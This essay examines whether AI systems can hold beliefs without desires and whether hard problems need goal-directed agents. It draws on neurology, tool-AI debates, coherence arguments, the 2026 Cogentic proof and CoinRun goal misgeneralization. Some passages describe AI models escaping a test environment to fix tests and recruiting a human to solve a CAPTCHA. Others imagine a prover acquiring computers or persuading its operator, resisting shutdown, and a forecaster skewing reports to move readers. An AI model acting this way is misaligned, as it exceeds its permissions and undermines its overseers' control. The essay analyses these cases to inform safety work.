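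A fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank but has no beliefs, so representing something is not enough for believing it. *Representationalists* hold that beliefs and desires depend on what goes on in the believer's head, and Eric Schwitzgebel thought that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind held some such view of belief. But many representationalists would distinguish a belief from a desire with the same content by its role in producing behaviour. If part of that role is helping the believer to get what it wants, the functionalist's objection applies here too.

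The best answer, I think many would agree, is to define the role by evidence and inference. 

A detective who supposes, for the sake of argument, that the butler is guilty can draw conclusions from this, and she can keep supposing it after finding a footprint that clears him. If she believed he was guilty, the footprint would tend to change her mind. A belief responds to evidence in this way and remains available as a premise in later inquiries. We can use these two features to distinguish beliefs from suppositions and from fuel gauges without mentioning desire.

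It also fits beliefs that hardly affect what anyone does. Someone who learns that Neptune has more moons than Mars may never act on it. A functionalist can reply that they would give the right answer in a quiz. But that requires only a desire to win the quiz, or some other desire that answering would serve, and it is hard to see why the belief would vanish if the person lost every such desire.

### The Weather Watchers

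In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson (2009) argues that philosophers of mind put too much weight on publicly observable behaviour and too little on conscious experience. His best-known example is the Weather Watchers, a race of intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They can't behave in any way and aren't even disposed to.

The Weather Watchers have desires, although people sometimes cite them as an example of minds that know but don't want. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes a passage that describes them as having "sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs, desires". A Weather Watcher may hope for sunshine all morning and be disappointed when it rains. If such creatures are possible, something can have desires without being disposed to act on them, but it doesn't follow that anything can have beliefs without desires.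 Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder also use the story to make a point about desire and action, according to Atheist Ethicist's *Thought Experiments on Desire* (2018).

The example still weakens the functionalist challenge. Stalnaker defined both belief and desire by dispositions to act, and the Weather Watchers have both states without the dispositions. If that definition is wrong, it gives us no reason to think that beliefs require desires. We could then imagine a second race, just as observant but indifferent to the weather and everything else. Strawson didn't describe such creatures, but the idea of them isn't obviously contradictory.

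A functionalist can answer that the original Weather Watchers do have the relevant dispositions, because they would move into the sun if they had legs. Most people accept some such conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a yellow mango and doesn't go out for one, but would if it were more convenient. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that if the conditions are too broad, it will always be true that someone with a desire would act on it if they could. The claim that desires are dispositions would then avoid counterexamples only by ruling nothing out.

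Strawson also claimed, as Roughley reports in *Wanting and Affect*, that wanting is internally related to pleasure and displeasure. Roughley agrees with him that wanting isn't at its core a disposition to act. But Strawson's creatures are conscious, which is much of why it is natural to credit them with a mental life. They offer less support for the idea that an unconscious machine could have beliefs.

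### Patients who start almost nothing by themselves

Some neurological patients come close to wanting nothing. After damage to both sides of the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain, some people do almost nothing of their own accord but can still act and reason when someone prompts them. Neurologists call this *auto-activation deficit*, or loss of psychic self-activation.

Some people with brain damage lose their drive but can still think well. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane first described this condition in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). The patient was a young man whose brain was damaged after a wasp sting. He had a "mental vacuum" and strong compulsions without the usual anxiety or doubt. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight patients with inertia and loss of drive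 but preserved intellectual function. Their movement problems were mild or absent, so paralysis or stiffness doesn't explain why they did so little.

Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dived into his pool, stopped swimming and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he didn't kick until he saw his daughter diving in to rescue him. An 18-year-old woman with the same syndrome stayed on a beach for hours after the shade had moved. She felt the heat, did nothing about it, and suffered second-degree burns.

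Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed one patient, LD, for three years. He was a 26-year-old kitchen aide who had spent 15 days in a coma after a heroin overdose. When he woke, he neither spoke nor started any activity unless someone stimulated him, and when asked directly he reported complete mental emptiness. These are some of his later scores:

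| Test | Typical score | After 15 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (visual puzzles) | 100 ± 15 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 ± 15 | 79 | 84 |
| Words produced for a given letter | 16 ± 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Sorting rules found in a card test | 5 ± 1 | 2 | 3 |

LD could solve visual puzzles about as well as the average person, though he started very little on his own. But he did badly on tests that required him to produce words or change strategy, so he isn't a clear example of intact reasoning without motivation. Between the two assessments, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, while his reasoning changed little. This suggests that drive and reasoning can recover separately, though a single case with widespread damage isn't enough to establish it.

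*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a purer case. KD, a 41-year-old man, became apathetic after strokes on both sides of his brain. His intelligence was in the normal range and he wasn't depressed, but he scored 8 out of 12 on a measure of apathy where any score above 4 is abnormal. He lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but after moving to a new flat he never set up his music system.

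### Whether the patients lack desires

These patients might have lost their desires, or their desires might no longer start actions. *Disconnecting force from money* tested which of these is true.

*Disconnecting force from money* reports an experiment on 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 with Parkinson's disease who were off medication. In one task, the experimenters told the patients how hard to squeeze a handgrip. In another, the patients could win various sums of money, and squeezing harder won them more. The experimenters also measured the patients' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal.

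The two groups followed instructions equally well, and their skin responded similarly to the money. But the patients with auto-activation deficit didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake, while those with Parkinson's did. The researchers concluded that the damage had disconnected movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards. This fits an account by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, summarized in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*. On their account, the damage leaves emotional processing intact but weakens the link between a reward and the behaviour that would earn it. The evidence is limited because the study had no healthy comparison group, and sweating at the sight of money isn't the same as wanting it.

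KD's results are harder to interpret. In one task, he had to look at a target when a traffic light turned green. If he looked *t* milliseconds after the change, he won 150 × *e*^(−*t*/100) pence, which is about 80p at 63 milliseconds but only 9p at 280. Since an eye movement takes about 200 milliseconds to start, he could win a large sum only by starting before the light changed and risking a 10p fine. The 19 healthy volunteers responded early on 42% of trials, and KD on 8%. In a second task, volunteers looked faster towards the side that paid money, but KD didn't.

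Adam and colleagues call this insensitivity to reward. But both tasks measured only what KD did, so he might have valued the money less, or valued it without this affecting his eye movements. An hour after a single dose of levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine, he began to take the gamble. His early responses rose from 14% at the start of the session to 43% at the end. A second drug worked even better, and he became less apathetic and more sociable. But LD took levodopa without any visible benefit.

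The answer also depends on what a desire is. If it is only a disposition to bring something about, Mr. M still had a desire to live, since seeing his daughter was enough to trigger it. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* likewise describes patients who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but can't get started. If desires must also produce feelings, as Sinhababu thinks, some patients seem to have lost many of theirs. A retired teacher with the syndrome told doctors that her nephew's death was tragic but "not such a big deal", though it would once have devastated her.

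 Scientific American, which reports her remark, adds that patients still feel hunger and pain.

The evidence mostly points to weakened desires and to desires that don't lead to action. It doesn't include anyone who has beliefs but no desires at all. The patients also formed most of their beliefs before they fell ill, when they had ordinary desires, so their cases can't show that a mind could acquire beliefs without ever wanting anything.

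They do show that we can be confident about a person's beliefs even when those beliefs lead to very little action. We know from what Mr. M said afterwards, not from any attempt to save himself, that he believed he was drowning. Even a patient whose mind seems blank can answer questions. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* found a complete daytime blank in six of 13 patients and a partial one in another. Two of those with a daytime blank reported dreams when researchers woke them from REM sleep. Patients who lack spontaneous thoughts can therefore still have other mental activity, and they certainly still have stored knowledge.

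### Whether a predictor believes its forecasts

Suppose a predictor gives accurate probabilities for any question but has no preference about how the world turns out. On Stalnaker's definition, it doesn't believe its own forecasts. Its internal states are information for its users. If a harbour master reads its forecast that a storm is likely and orders the boats in to protect them, the belief and the desire are both his.

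If having beliefs is a matter of responding to evidence and drawing inferences, the predictor probably has them. Unlike a tide table, it changes its forecasts in response to new evidence and can work out consequences that nobody wrote down for it. The case for belief is stronger with a system that uses the same information to answer many questions than with one that only turns weather readings into weather maps.

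Interpretationism gives a less stable answer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" as an agent with beliefs and desires is such an agent. Dennett also required this kind of description to explain a system better than its physics or design does. We could predict a weather model by supposing that it wants to forecast accurately, but that description adds little to the explanation. A large language model's calculations are much harder to follow, so describing it as an agent might be the best explanation available. The model would then have a desire as well as beliefs, perhaps a desire to answer correctly. List expects many people to find this approach too dependent on the observer, and asks instead whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard the system as an agent.

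Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these theories to *language agents*, which combine a language model with code and a written memory. Their main example comes from a simulated town called Smallville, where each character starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals. One character's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the character believes what its memory file records as fact and desires what the file lists as a desire. They conclude that both functionalist theories based on dispositions and interpretationist theories imply that such agents have beliefs and desires.

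Their argument doesn't extend to a bare predictor, because they say that a language model by itself can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. But on these theories, a developer may need to add only a few sentences about a goal, and some code that keeps returning to them, to give the combined system a desire.

Some theories of desire require consciousness. On the *hedonic theory*, to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. If machines can't feel pleasure, they have no desires, so an unconscious predictor could have beliefs without desires, provided that belief doesn't also require consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so he would count such a machine as at most a borderline believer. A machine without genuine desires could still be dangerous, as Petersen's paperclip machine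 illustrates.

### Asking about safety without settling the dispute

A safety engineer doesn't need to know which theory of belief is right. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, suggests calling an AI system an agent insofar as its behaviour adapts *as if* it had beliefs and goals. We can treat a predictor similarly, by asking whether its internal states carry accurate information about the world and whether anything in it selects its answers for their effects. A functionalist may deny that the first is a belief, and a hedonic theorist may deny that the second is a desire, but they can agree about whether the system contains them.

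For example, engineers could repeatedly give a model the same data about an approaching hurricane and change only what they tell it about who will read the forecast. The readers can't affect the storm, so the forecast should stay the same. If it changes, the model might be trying to influence the readers, or it might have learned from its training data that local newspapers exaggerate. The engineers could then vary what the readers will do with the forecast. If the model reports a higher probability whenever that would cause an evacuation, and finds new ways to cause one when the first fails, it is behaving as if it wanted people to leave. The engineers could also look for a state inside the model that represents the evacuation and check whether altering it changes the forecast.

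Behaviour alone might be misleading, since a system could have a goal that affects its answers only in situations that the tests don't cover. In the dispute about the Weather Watchers, Milligan may be right that "it would act if it could" is too broad a condition for defining desire, but it is the condition that matters for safety. The Weather Watchers will never be able to move, whereas a developer can connect a predictor to the internet in an afternoon. A test of whether a predictor is inert therefore has to cover what it would do with tools it doesn't yet have.

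## Whether hard problems can be solved without motivation

Forecasting the weather doesn't seem to require desires, but proving a new theorem or running a two-year engineering project seems to, because something has to decide what to try next and carry on when an attempt fails. Several AI researchers think any system able to do this well will want things, whatever philosophers conclude about belief and desire in general. Others think very capable AI could consist of tools or services, with people supplying the goals.

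### Tools and services

The idea of tool AI owes most to Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) criticized a charity that studied the dangers of AI. The institute assumed that a very capable AI would have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and would try to make that number as high as possible. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't work like this. It scores routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can ask for another, and nothing in the program would make it trick her into taking the first.

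In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both first work out which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could make nearly all modern software work as a tool, and that tools should be our default picture of advanced AI. He also distinguished a tool from an "oracle" that people trap in a box, because a tool has no motives that need restraining.

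Some people had objected to Karnofsky that scoring the options well might require more data, and that gathering data is itself an action. He replied that a tool works from a fixed data set, *D*. If more data would help, it can report what to collect and why, and leave the decision to people. Others thought that an AI that improved itself would inevitably become an agent. Karnofsky suggested that people could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool.

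Karnofsky's separation works best when programmers write the search themselves. Nobody writes the individual steps inside a neural network, so the part that works out the answer could contain planning that nobody asked for. Developers can still keep something like his distinction by leaving out the scaffold around a language model, so that a person has to judge each answer.

*Tools want to become agents* describes how using an AI as a tool could go wrong. In its scenario, someone asks the tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be far cleverer than they are, so the best plan will often be to let it act. The tool wouldn't be deceiving anyone by reporting this, but a user who always followed the best plan would soon have an agent.

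Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a single mind pursuing its own aims. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services that each perform bounded tasks, including the tasks involved in developing new AI. Progress could then speed up without any system that wanted to improve itself. Agents would be one kind of product among others, not "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* illustrates the idea with a superintelligent Google Translate, which might handle multilingual puns better than any human translator but would still be a translation app.

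Drexler still holds this view. His *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (November 2025) traces our intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example came from biological evolution. AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of two years of essays, describes AI as "a resource, not a thing", by which he means a growing capacity to design, build and run complex systems. He notes that systems with many components have become dominant and that "agentic" workflows organize them around particular tasks. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026) credits him with realizing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a collection of services rather than one inscrutable agent.

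That prediction has held up well. But Drexler's scheme allows for agents, so it doesn't settle whether the most difficult services need them. Even if tools could do the work, few people might choose them, as the technology writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a person's checking takes a fraction *h* of a job's time, speeding up everything else can't make the job more than 1/*h* times faster. When checking accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program only doubles the speed. The checker may also stop improving the results. In chess contests between teams of humans and programs, people at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 wins increasingly came from exploiting the other side's human errors, including misclicks.

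### Choosing what to think about next

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because thinking and learning involve choices at every level. A network can focus on one part of its input, compute for longer on a hard case, select the examples it learns from, or request new data.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a compound breaks down, to within a thousandth of the range she can test. Picking temperatures at random would take on the order of 1,000 tests, but starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time would take only 10, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Branwen cites similar gains for machine learning systems that choose their own data.

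The Go program AlphaGo is a more dramatic example. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, then played against itself. According to Branwen, this self-play took it from professional to superhuman level. Self-play let it explore positions that never came up in the human games.

Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it can match any tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to act. Even so, a tool might still be good enough to solve a particular hard problem.

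Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, makes a related argument about discovery. People who work out something new follow a line of thought, notice whether it is getting anywhere, and then continue or try another. Byrnes thinks an AI would have to learn which thoughts are worth pursuing, through something like reinforcement learning applied to thinking.

For example, imagine a program with 30 minutes to prove a theorem that would follow from either of two lemmas, which are smaller results used as steps. There is a 50% chance that the program's method can prove lemma A at all. If it can, each minute of work has a 10% chance of success. Each minute on lemma B has a steady 3% chance. After *n* failed minutes on A, the chance that the next minute succeeds is:

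0.1 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1)

The chance that the next attempt at lemma A succeeds starts at 5% and falls with each failure, because each failure is evidence that A is a dead end. After nine failures it is about 2.8%, which is lower than the chance for B, so a program that always works on the more promising lemma will switch to B. Switching gives it a 63% chance of finishing in time, compared with 60% if it works only on B and 48% if it works only on A.

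A program that searches for a proof needs some way to choose between lemmas, but comparing two numbers is enough. We might say that the program wants a proof, in the thin sense of "desire", but it doesn't follow that it wants anything in the outside world. It can choose only between lemmas, so, like a chess engine, it can't resist being switched off.

Suppose the program can also spend two minutes renting a second computer that doubles its speed. It could then do 56 minutes of work in the remaining 28, which would raise its chance of success to 83%. If it instead persuaded its operator to give it an hour, the chance would rise to 85%. A program that chose whatever made a proof most likely would now have a reason to acquire computers and influence people. It would be choosing by the same standard as before, but applying that standard to actions in the world as well as to lemmas.

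A preference among thoughts can easily become a preference about the world, though it doesn't have to. A designer can prevent this in a narrow theorem prover by letting it choose only among lemmas. This is harder with a general reasoner, which can also think about how to persuade its operator and may have learned in training that such thoughts lead to success. Karnofsky's idea of treating the data as fixed suggests a remedy. The system could judge each line of thought only by how much it would improve the answer with the data and computing time already available. It is unclear whether training can instil that standard in a general reasoner, though LawZero's design is partly an attempt to do so.

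Branwen doubts that a sharp boundary separates a system's thinking from its environment. Google Maps only gives directions, but drivers follow them, and this changes the traffic that the program predicts. Even so, the program has no preference about traffic unless it chooses directions for their effect on traffic.

Someone could also accept that these choices help but think they matter less than Branwen supposes. Much of a language model's ability may come from pretraining on fixed text, where the network doesn't select its data or act on anything. A fairly simple layer of goal-directed control could then put that ability to use. In that case, most of the knowledge would be in one part and the goals in another, so engineers could replace the controlling part without losing the knowledge.

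### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, bases his argument on what long tasks require. In 2023 some people were saying that language models had turned out not to want much, and that those who had predicted agents should change their minds. Soares replied that the models' lack of apparent desires and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. His argument has five steps:

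1. A long task requires bringing a large and partly hidden world into a particular state.
2. Along the way there will be obstacles that no plan foresaw.
3. To succeed reliably, a system has to find a way round each obstacle and return to the same target.
4. A system that brings about one outcome from many starting points, despite many obstacles, wants that outcome "in the behaviourist sense".
5. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants things in the behaviourist sense.

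A simple calculation supports the third step. Suppose a project has 50 stages, and each has a 10% chance of going wrong. A system that gives up at the first problem will finish only 0.5% of the time. If it can recover from nine problems out of ten, it will finish about 60% of the time.

Soares claims only that the ability to do long tasks and wanting go together, and that both come in degrees. He takes no position on what the system feels or how it works inside. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it ejected any oranges, crawled to the pantry to fetch apples and plugged itself in.

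Soares himself calls the point almost tautological. If wanting an outcome just means reliably steering towards it despite obstacles, then anything that reliably completes long tasks wants something. The more worrying conclusion, that a system good at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle, depends on what the system is steering towards.

Two coding agents could be equally good at recovering from errors but have different aims. One aims to make the tests pass, while the other aims to do whatever its user currently wants done about the tests. Both want something in Soares's sense, but only the first has a reason to keep working when the user tells it to stop. Soares could answer that developers can't reliably choose which kind they get. He argues separately that training for one target can produce a system that pursues others, as evolution selected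 people for having descendants and people then invented birth control. This is plausible, but it is a further claim about training, and he says he supports it with even less argument.

An agent doesn't have to persist indefinitely. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent that proposes a solution, checks it for flaws, and revises it or tries another. Aletheia can also report that it has failed, and Google DeepMind found that this made researchers more efficient.

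Soares's argument applies to whatever carries out the whole task, which may be a person using tools. An architect can spend two years getting a building finished, returning to the same goal after each setback, while her design software only answers questions about loads and costs. Together they reliably reach the goal, but only she wants the building finished. Drexler's services could work the same way. However, if the software starts to handle setbacks too, it will account for more of the goal-directed behaviour.

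*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AIs will become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It mentions OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that came up with a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. These are good examples of models getting around obstacles, but weaker evidence of a desire that would outlast the task.

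In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a review of the book for Computational Complexity, a complexity theorist had no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI determined to destroy humanity could do so, but questioned whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Soares can reply that his argument concerns how a system behaves and leaves open whether it really wants anything. His critics would do better to argue that long tasks don't require a system to behave as though it wants things, or that such behaviour can stay within the limits people set.

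### Money pumps and utility functions

Coherence arguments are meant to establish a similar conclusion from the theory of rational choice. Suppose a machine prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. It will pay $1 to exchange a drink for one it prefers.

| Exchange | Drink afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Tea | $100 |
| Tea for cocoa | Cocoa | $99 |
| Cocoa for coffee | Coffee | $98 |
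| Coffee for tea | Tea | $97 |

After 33 rounds, the machine has the same tea and $1. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. A machine whose preferences don't run in a circle avoids this one. If its preferences also meet a few other conditions, including that it can rank any two options, a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern applies. The theorem shows that the machine chooses as if it assigned each outcome *x* a utility *u*(*x*) and maximized the expected utility, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x*:

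*EU* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *u*(*x*)

Defenders of coherence arguments reason that nobody could exploit a superintelligence in this way, so it would act as if it were maximizing a utility function. They conclude that it would have goals, and the instrumental reasons that come with them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Let π be the rule that determines what a system does, and let *h* be a complete history of its actions and everything that happens to it. We can then define a utility function as follows:

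*u*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is one that π would produce, and 0 otherwise

The system gets the highest possible utility just by behaving as it does. The same is true of a calculator, a robot that only twitches, and the machine that keeps paying to get its tea back. Karnofsky had made a similar point about Google Maps. He wrote that one could fit a utility function to its actions, but that wouldn't mean it was driven to maximize a single quantity. But Shah thought a system with an explicit utility function written into its program would usually be goal-directed, since a function someone can write down is probably fairly simple.

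One reply to Shah is that a system has goals when they give the simplest explanation of what it does. "It is trying to win" describes a chess engine's behaviour much more briefly than a list of its moves, whereas a utility function for the twitching robot would just list its twitches. Laurent Orseau and colleagues developed a way to calculate this and tested it on movements in small simulated environments. Their method classed a system that ran in circles as a device and one that headed straight for a particular area as an agent. The test is sensible, but it depends on observing what a system does, so the reply no longer shows in advance that every capable system will have goals.

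Richard Ngo similarly argues that coherence theorems are informative about real systems only if we restrict preferences to things that people consider relevant, such as which drink the machine has and how much money is left. He thinks it is clearer to talk about goal-directedness directly.

A defender could also say that developers will make sure their systems have the relevant preferences. A bank, for example, will train a trading program not to waste money. That is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on what developers reward, and many developers will train systems that don't trade at all.

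The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects a different part of the argument. He denies that any theorem shows a machine with gaps in its preferences must be exploitable. Suppose a machine has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo. It prefers Rome with $1 to Rome alone, but still has no preference between Rome with $1 and Oslo. Someone might get it to trade Rome with $1 for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome alone, leaving it $1 worse off.

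Thornley points out that the machine can avoid this by following a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it had given up Rome with $1 for Oslo, it would refuse to trade Oslo for Rome alone. Nobody can exploit it in this way, even though no utility function represents its preferences. Such a function would have to assign equal utilities to Oslo and both versions of Rome, which would mean that the extra dollar was worth nothing.

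John Wentworth and David Lorell reply that a machine with gaps could often do better on average by committing in advance to certain exchanges, which would fill the gaps. The rule also makes the machine hard to recognize, since a machine that preferred Oslo would have made the same choices. But Thornley's argument requires only that a capable machine with gaps be possible. He has proposed training AI agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown or to seek it.

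Coherence arguments apply to systems that make choices, but a similar argument applies to predictions. Suppose a predictor gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. A user who trusted it might pay 60 cents for each of two bets that pay $1, one on rain and one against. The user would spend $1.20 and get back $1, so the developers would have good reason to correct the predictor. Correcting its probabilities to add up to 100% would make it coherent without giving it a preference about rain.

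### Sutton's definition and AlphaFold

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks intelligence requires having a goal. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he endorsed John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He didn't count predicting the next word as a real goal because it doesn't aim to change the world. Under McCarthy's definition, as under Jebari and Lundborg's, nothing without goals counts as intelligent, but that doesn't limit what a system without goals could do.

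Sutton also has an argument that doesn't depend on the definition. He thinks that without a goal, nothing makes one action better than another, so a system can't learn from the results of its actions.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good example of a system that learned to solve a hard problem without a goal of its own. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 known structures, adjusting the network to bring its predictions closer to the measured shapes. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

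During AlphaFold's training, the training algorithm supplied the standard for judging predictions. The finished network turns a sequence of amino acids into a shape, and nothing suggests that it cares whether the shape is right. Sutton may be correct that learning requires a standard, but the learner doesn't have to want to meet it. He could reply that AlphaFold stops learning once its training ends, and so is useful without being intelligent, but someone who wants a tool AI could happily accept that description.

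AlphaFold has advantages that many hard problems don't offer. Biologists had already solved many examples, and the question always takes the same form. People chose the problem, designed the network and decided how to use the predictions. Kohli (2026), who set up Google DeepMind's AI for Science programme, expects agentic systems to reshape how scientists make discoveries. Such systems could take over some of the decisions that people made for AlphaFold.

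### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a harder test for tool AI because nobody can train a system on a proof that hasn't been found yet. On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic, a system of many AI agents, discovered the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The agents ran on an internal version of Google's Gemini 4 model. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reports that the proof and a companion paper total 261 pages.

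Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields, and a structure called the class group measures how badly it fails. For some elements of the class group, combining five copies of the element gives the identity element. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the number of such elements would average exactly 2 across one large family of these fields. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for three copies instead of five in 1971, but for five they couldn't show that the average was finite.

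The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes how Cogentic works. A coordinator divides the problem into several lines of attack, and separate provers explore them in parallel. Some reviewers then check each draft, while others compare drafts to find shared mistakes. The reviewers assume that every step is wrong until it is proved. When a draft fails, the system saves any lemma that passed checking in a permanent record, which also lists dead ends.

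Cogentic's behaviour was goal-directed in the way Soares describes. It kept returning to the same problem, first improving the old bound, then showing that the average was finite, and finally proving that it was exactly 2. But people supplied some of the direction. After Cogentic showed that the average was finite, the researchers pushed it to find the exact value. Pagano later worked out the main idea from Cogentic's proof, turned it into a general method, and gave it to the agents, which used it to prove further results.

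Cogentic's coordinator chooses what the system thinks about, but it isn't allowed to have mathematical opinions, such as a guess at the answer or a preference for one approach. It only assigns resources and looks for possibilities that the provers have missed. As Branwen and Byrnes argue, something has to steer a long piece of reasoning, but it can do so without any preference about how the mathematics turns out.

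Other results from 2026 also suggest that organizing models into agents helps a great deal. A Google DeepMind system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems, while the model by itself scored 19% (AI Beat, 2026). Some of the difference may come from the extra computation that a team of agents uses rather than from the way it pursues a goal. In August, Google (2026) reported that agent teams, which can work for hours or days, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

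Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes some of the year's mathematical results that algorithms conjectured, proved and checked with little human help, and others that grew out of long conversations between mathematicians and chatbots. In those conversations, a person could decide which ideas to pursue and when to give up, much as Karnofsky imagined.

The Cohen–Lenstra proof therefore shows that leading systems are agents, but not that they had to be. Developers had good reasons to build agents even if another approach would have worked. A sufficiently good predictor might need much less steering. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps with ten plausible choices at each. Random guessing would almost never produce it, since there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. If a model predicted the right next step 95% of the time, it would get all 100 right in about one attempt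 in 170. A few lines of code could then sample complete proofs from the model and run each through a proof checker until one passed. This loop would have a target in Soares's sense, but it couldn't plan how to reach it, and the model would only be predicting the next step.

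## Goals and planning found inside game-playing networks

Small game-playing networks are much easier to examine for goals than large language models. Developers reward language models for many different things, and a goal could be almost anywhere inside them. With a small game-playing network, researchers know exactly what earned a reward, can read every number inside the network, and can change a number that seems to represent a goal to see whether the behaviour changes too.

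Animal psychologists face a similar problem. A rat that runs to the water in a maze may be guided by a goal, or it may have a habit of turning left. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a standard test in which experimenters change the setup so that the old behaviour no longer leads to the reward, for example by moving the water. If the rat stops going to the old place after little retraining, they take this as evidence of a goal. AI researchers have run similar tests on networks by moving the source of the reward.

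### Skill without the intended goal

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They missed it slightly less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

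Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward was correct throughout, so an agent can become skilled at a task without coming to pursue what its training rewarded. More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could handle coins placed anywhere.

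It is less clear what the agents were pursuing instead. They had a component called a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was coming, a quantity engineers call "value". Its estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no noticeable difference. Yet the agent did not seem to be trying to reach the wall, because when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. A system's value estimates therefore needn't correspond to what it is trying to achieve.

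The agent may not have been trying to achieve anything. A simple rule, such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way", might produce much the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the related problem of how to distinguish a goal from a more specific one. The permeable wall makes "reach the wall" an unlikely description, but many others still fit. Langosco and colleagues state that their results don't demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a network learns its own optimization process.

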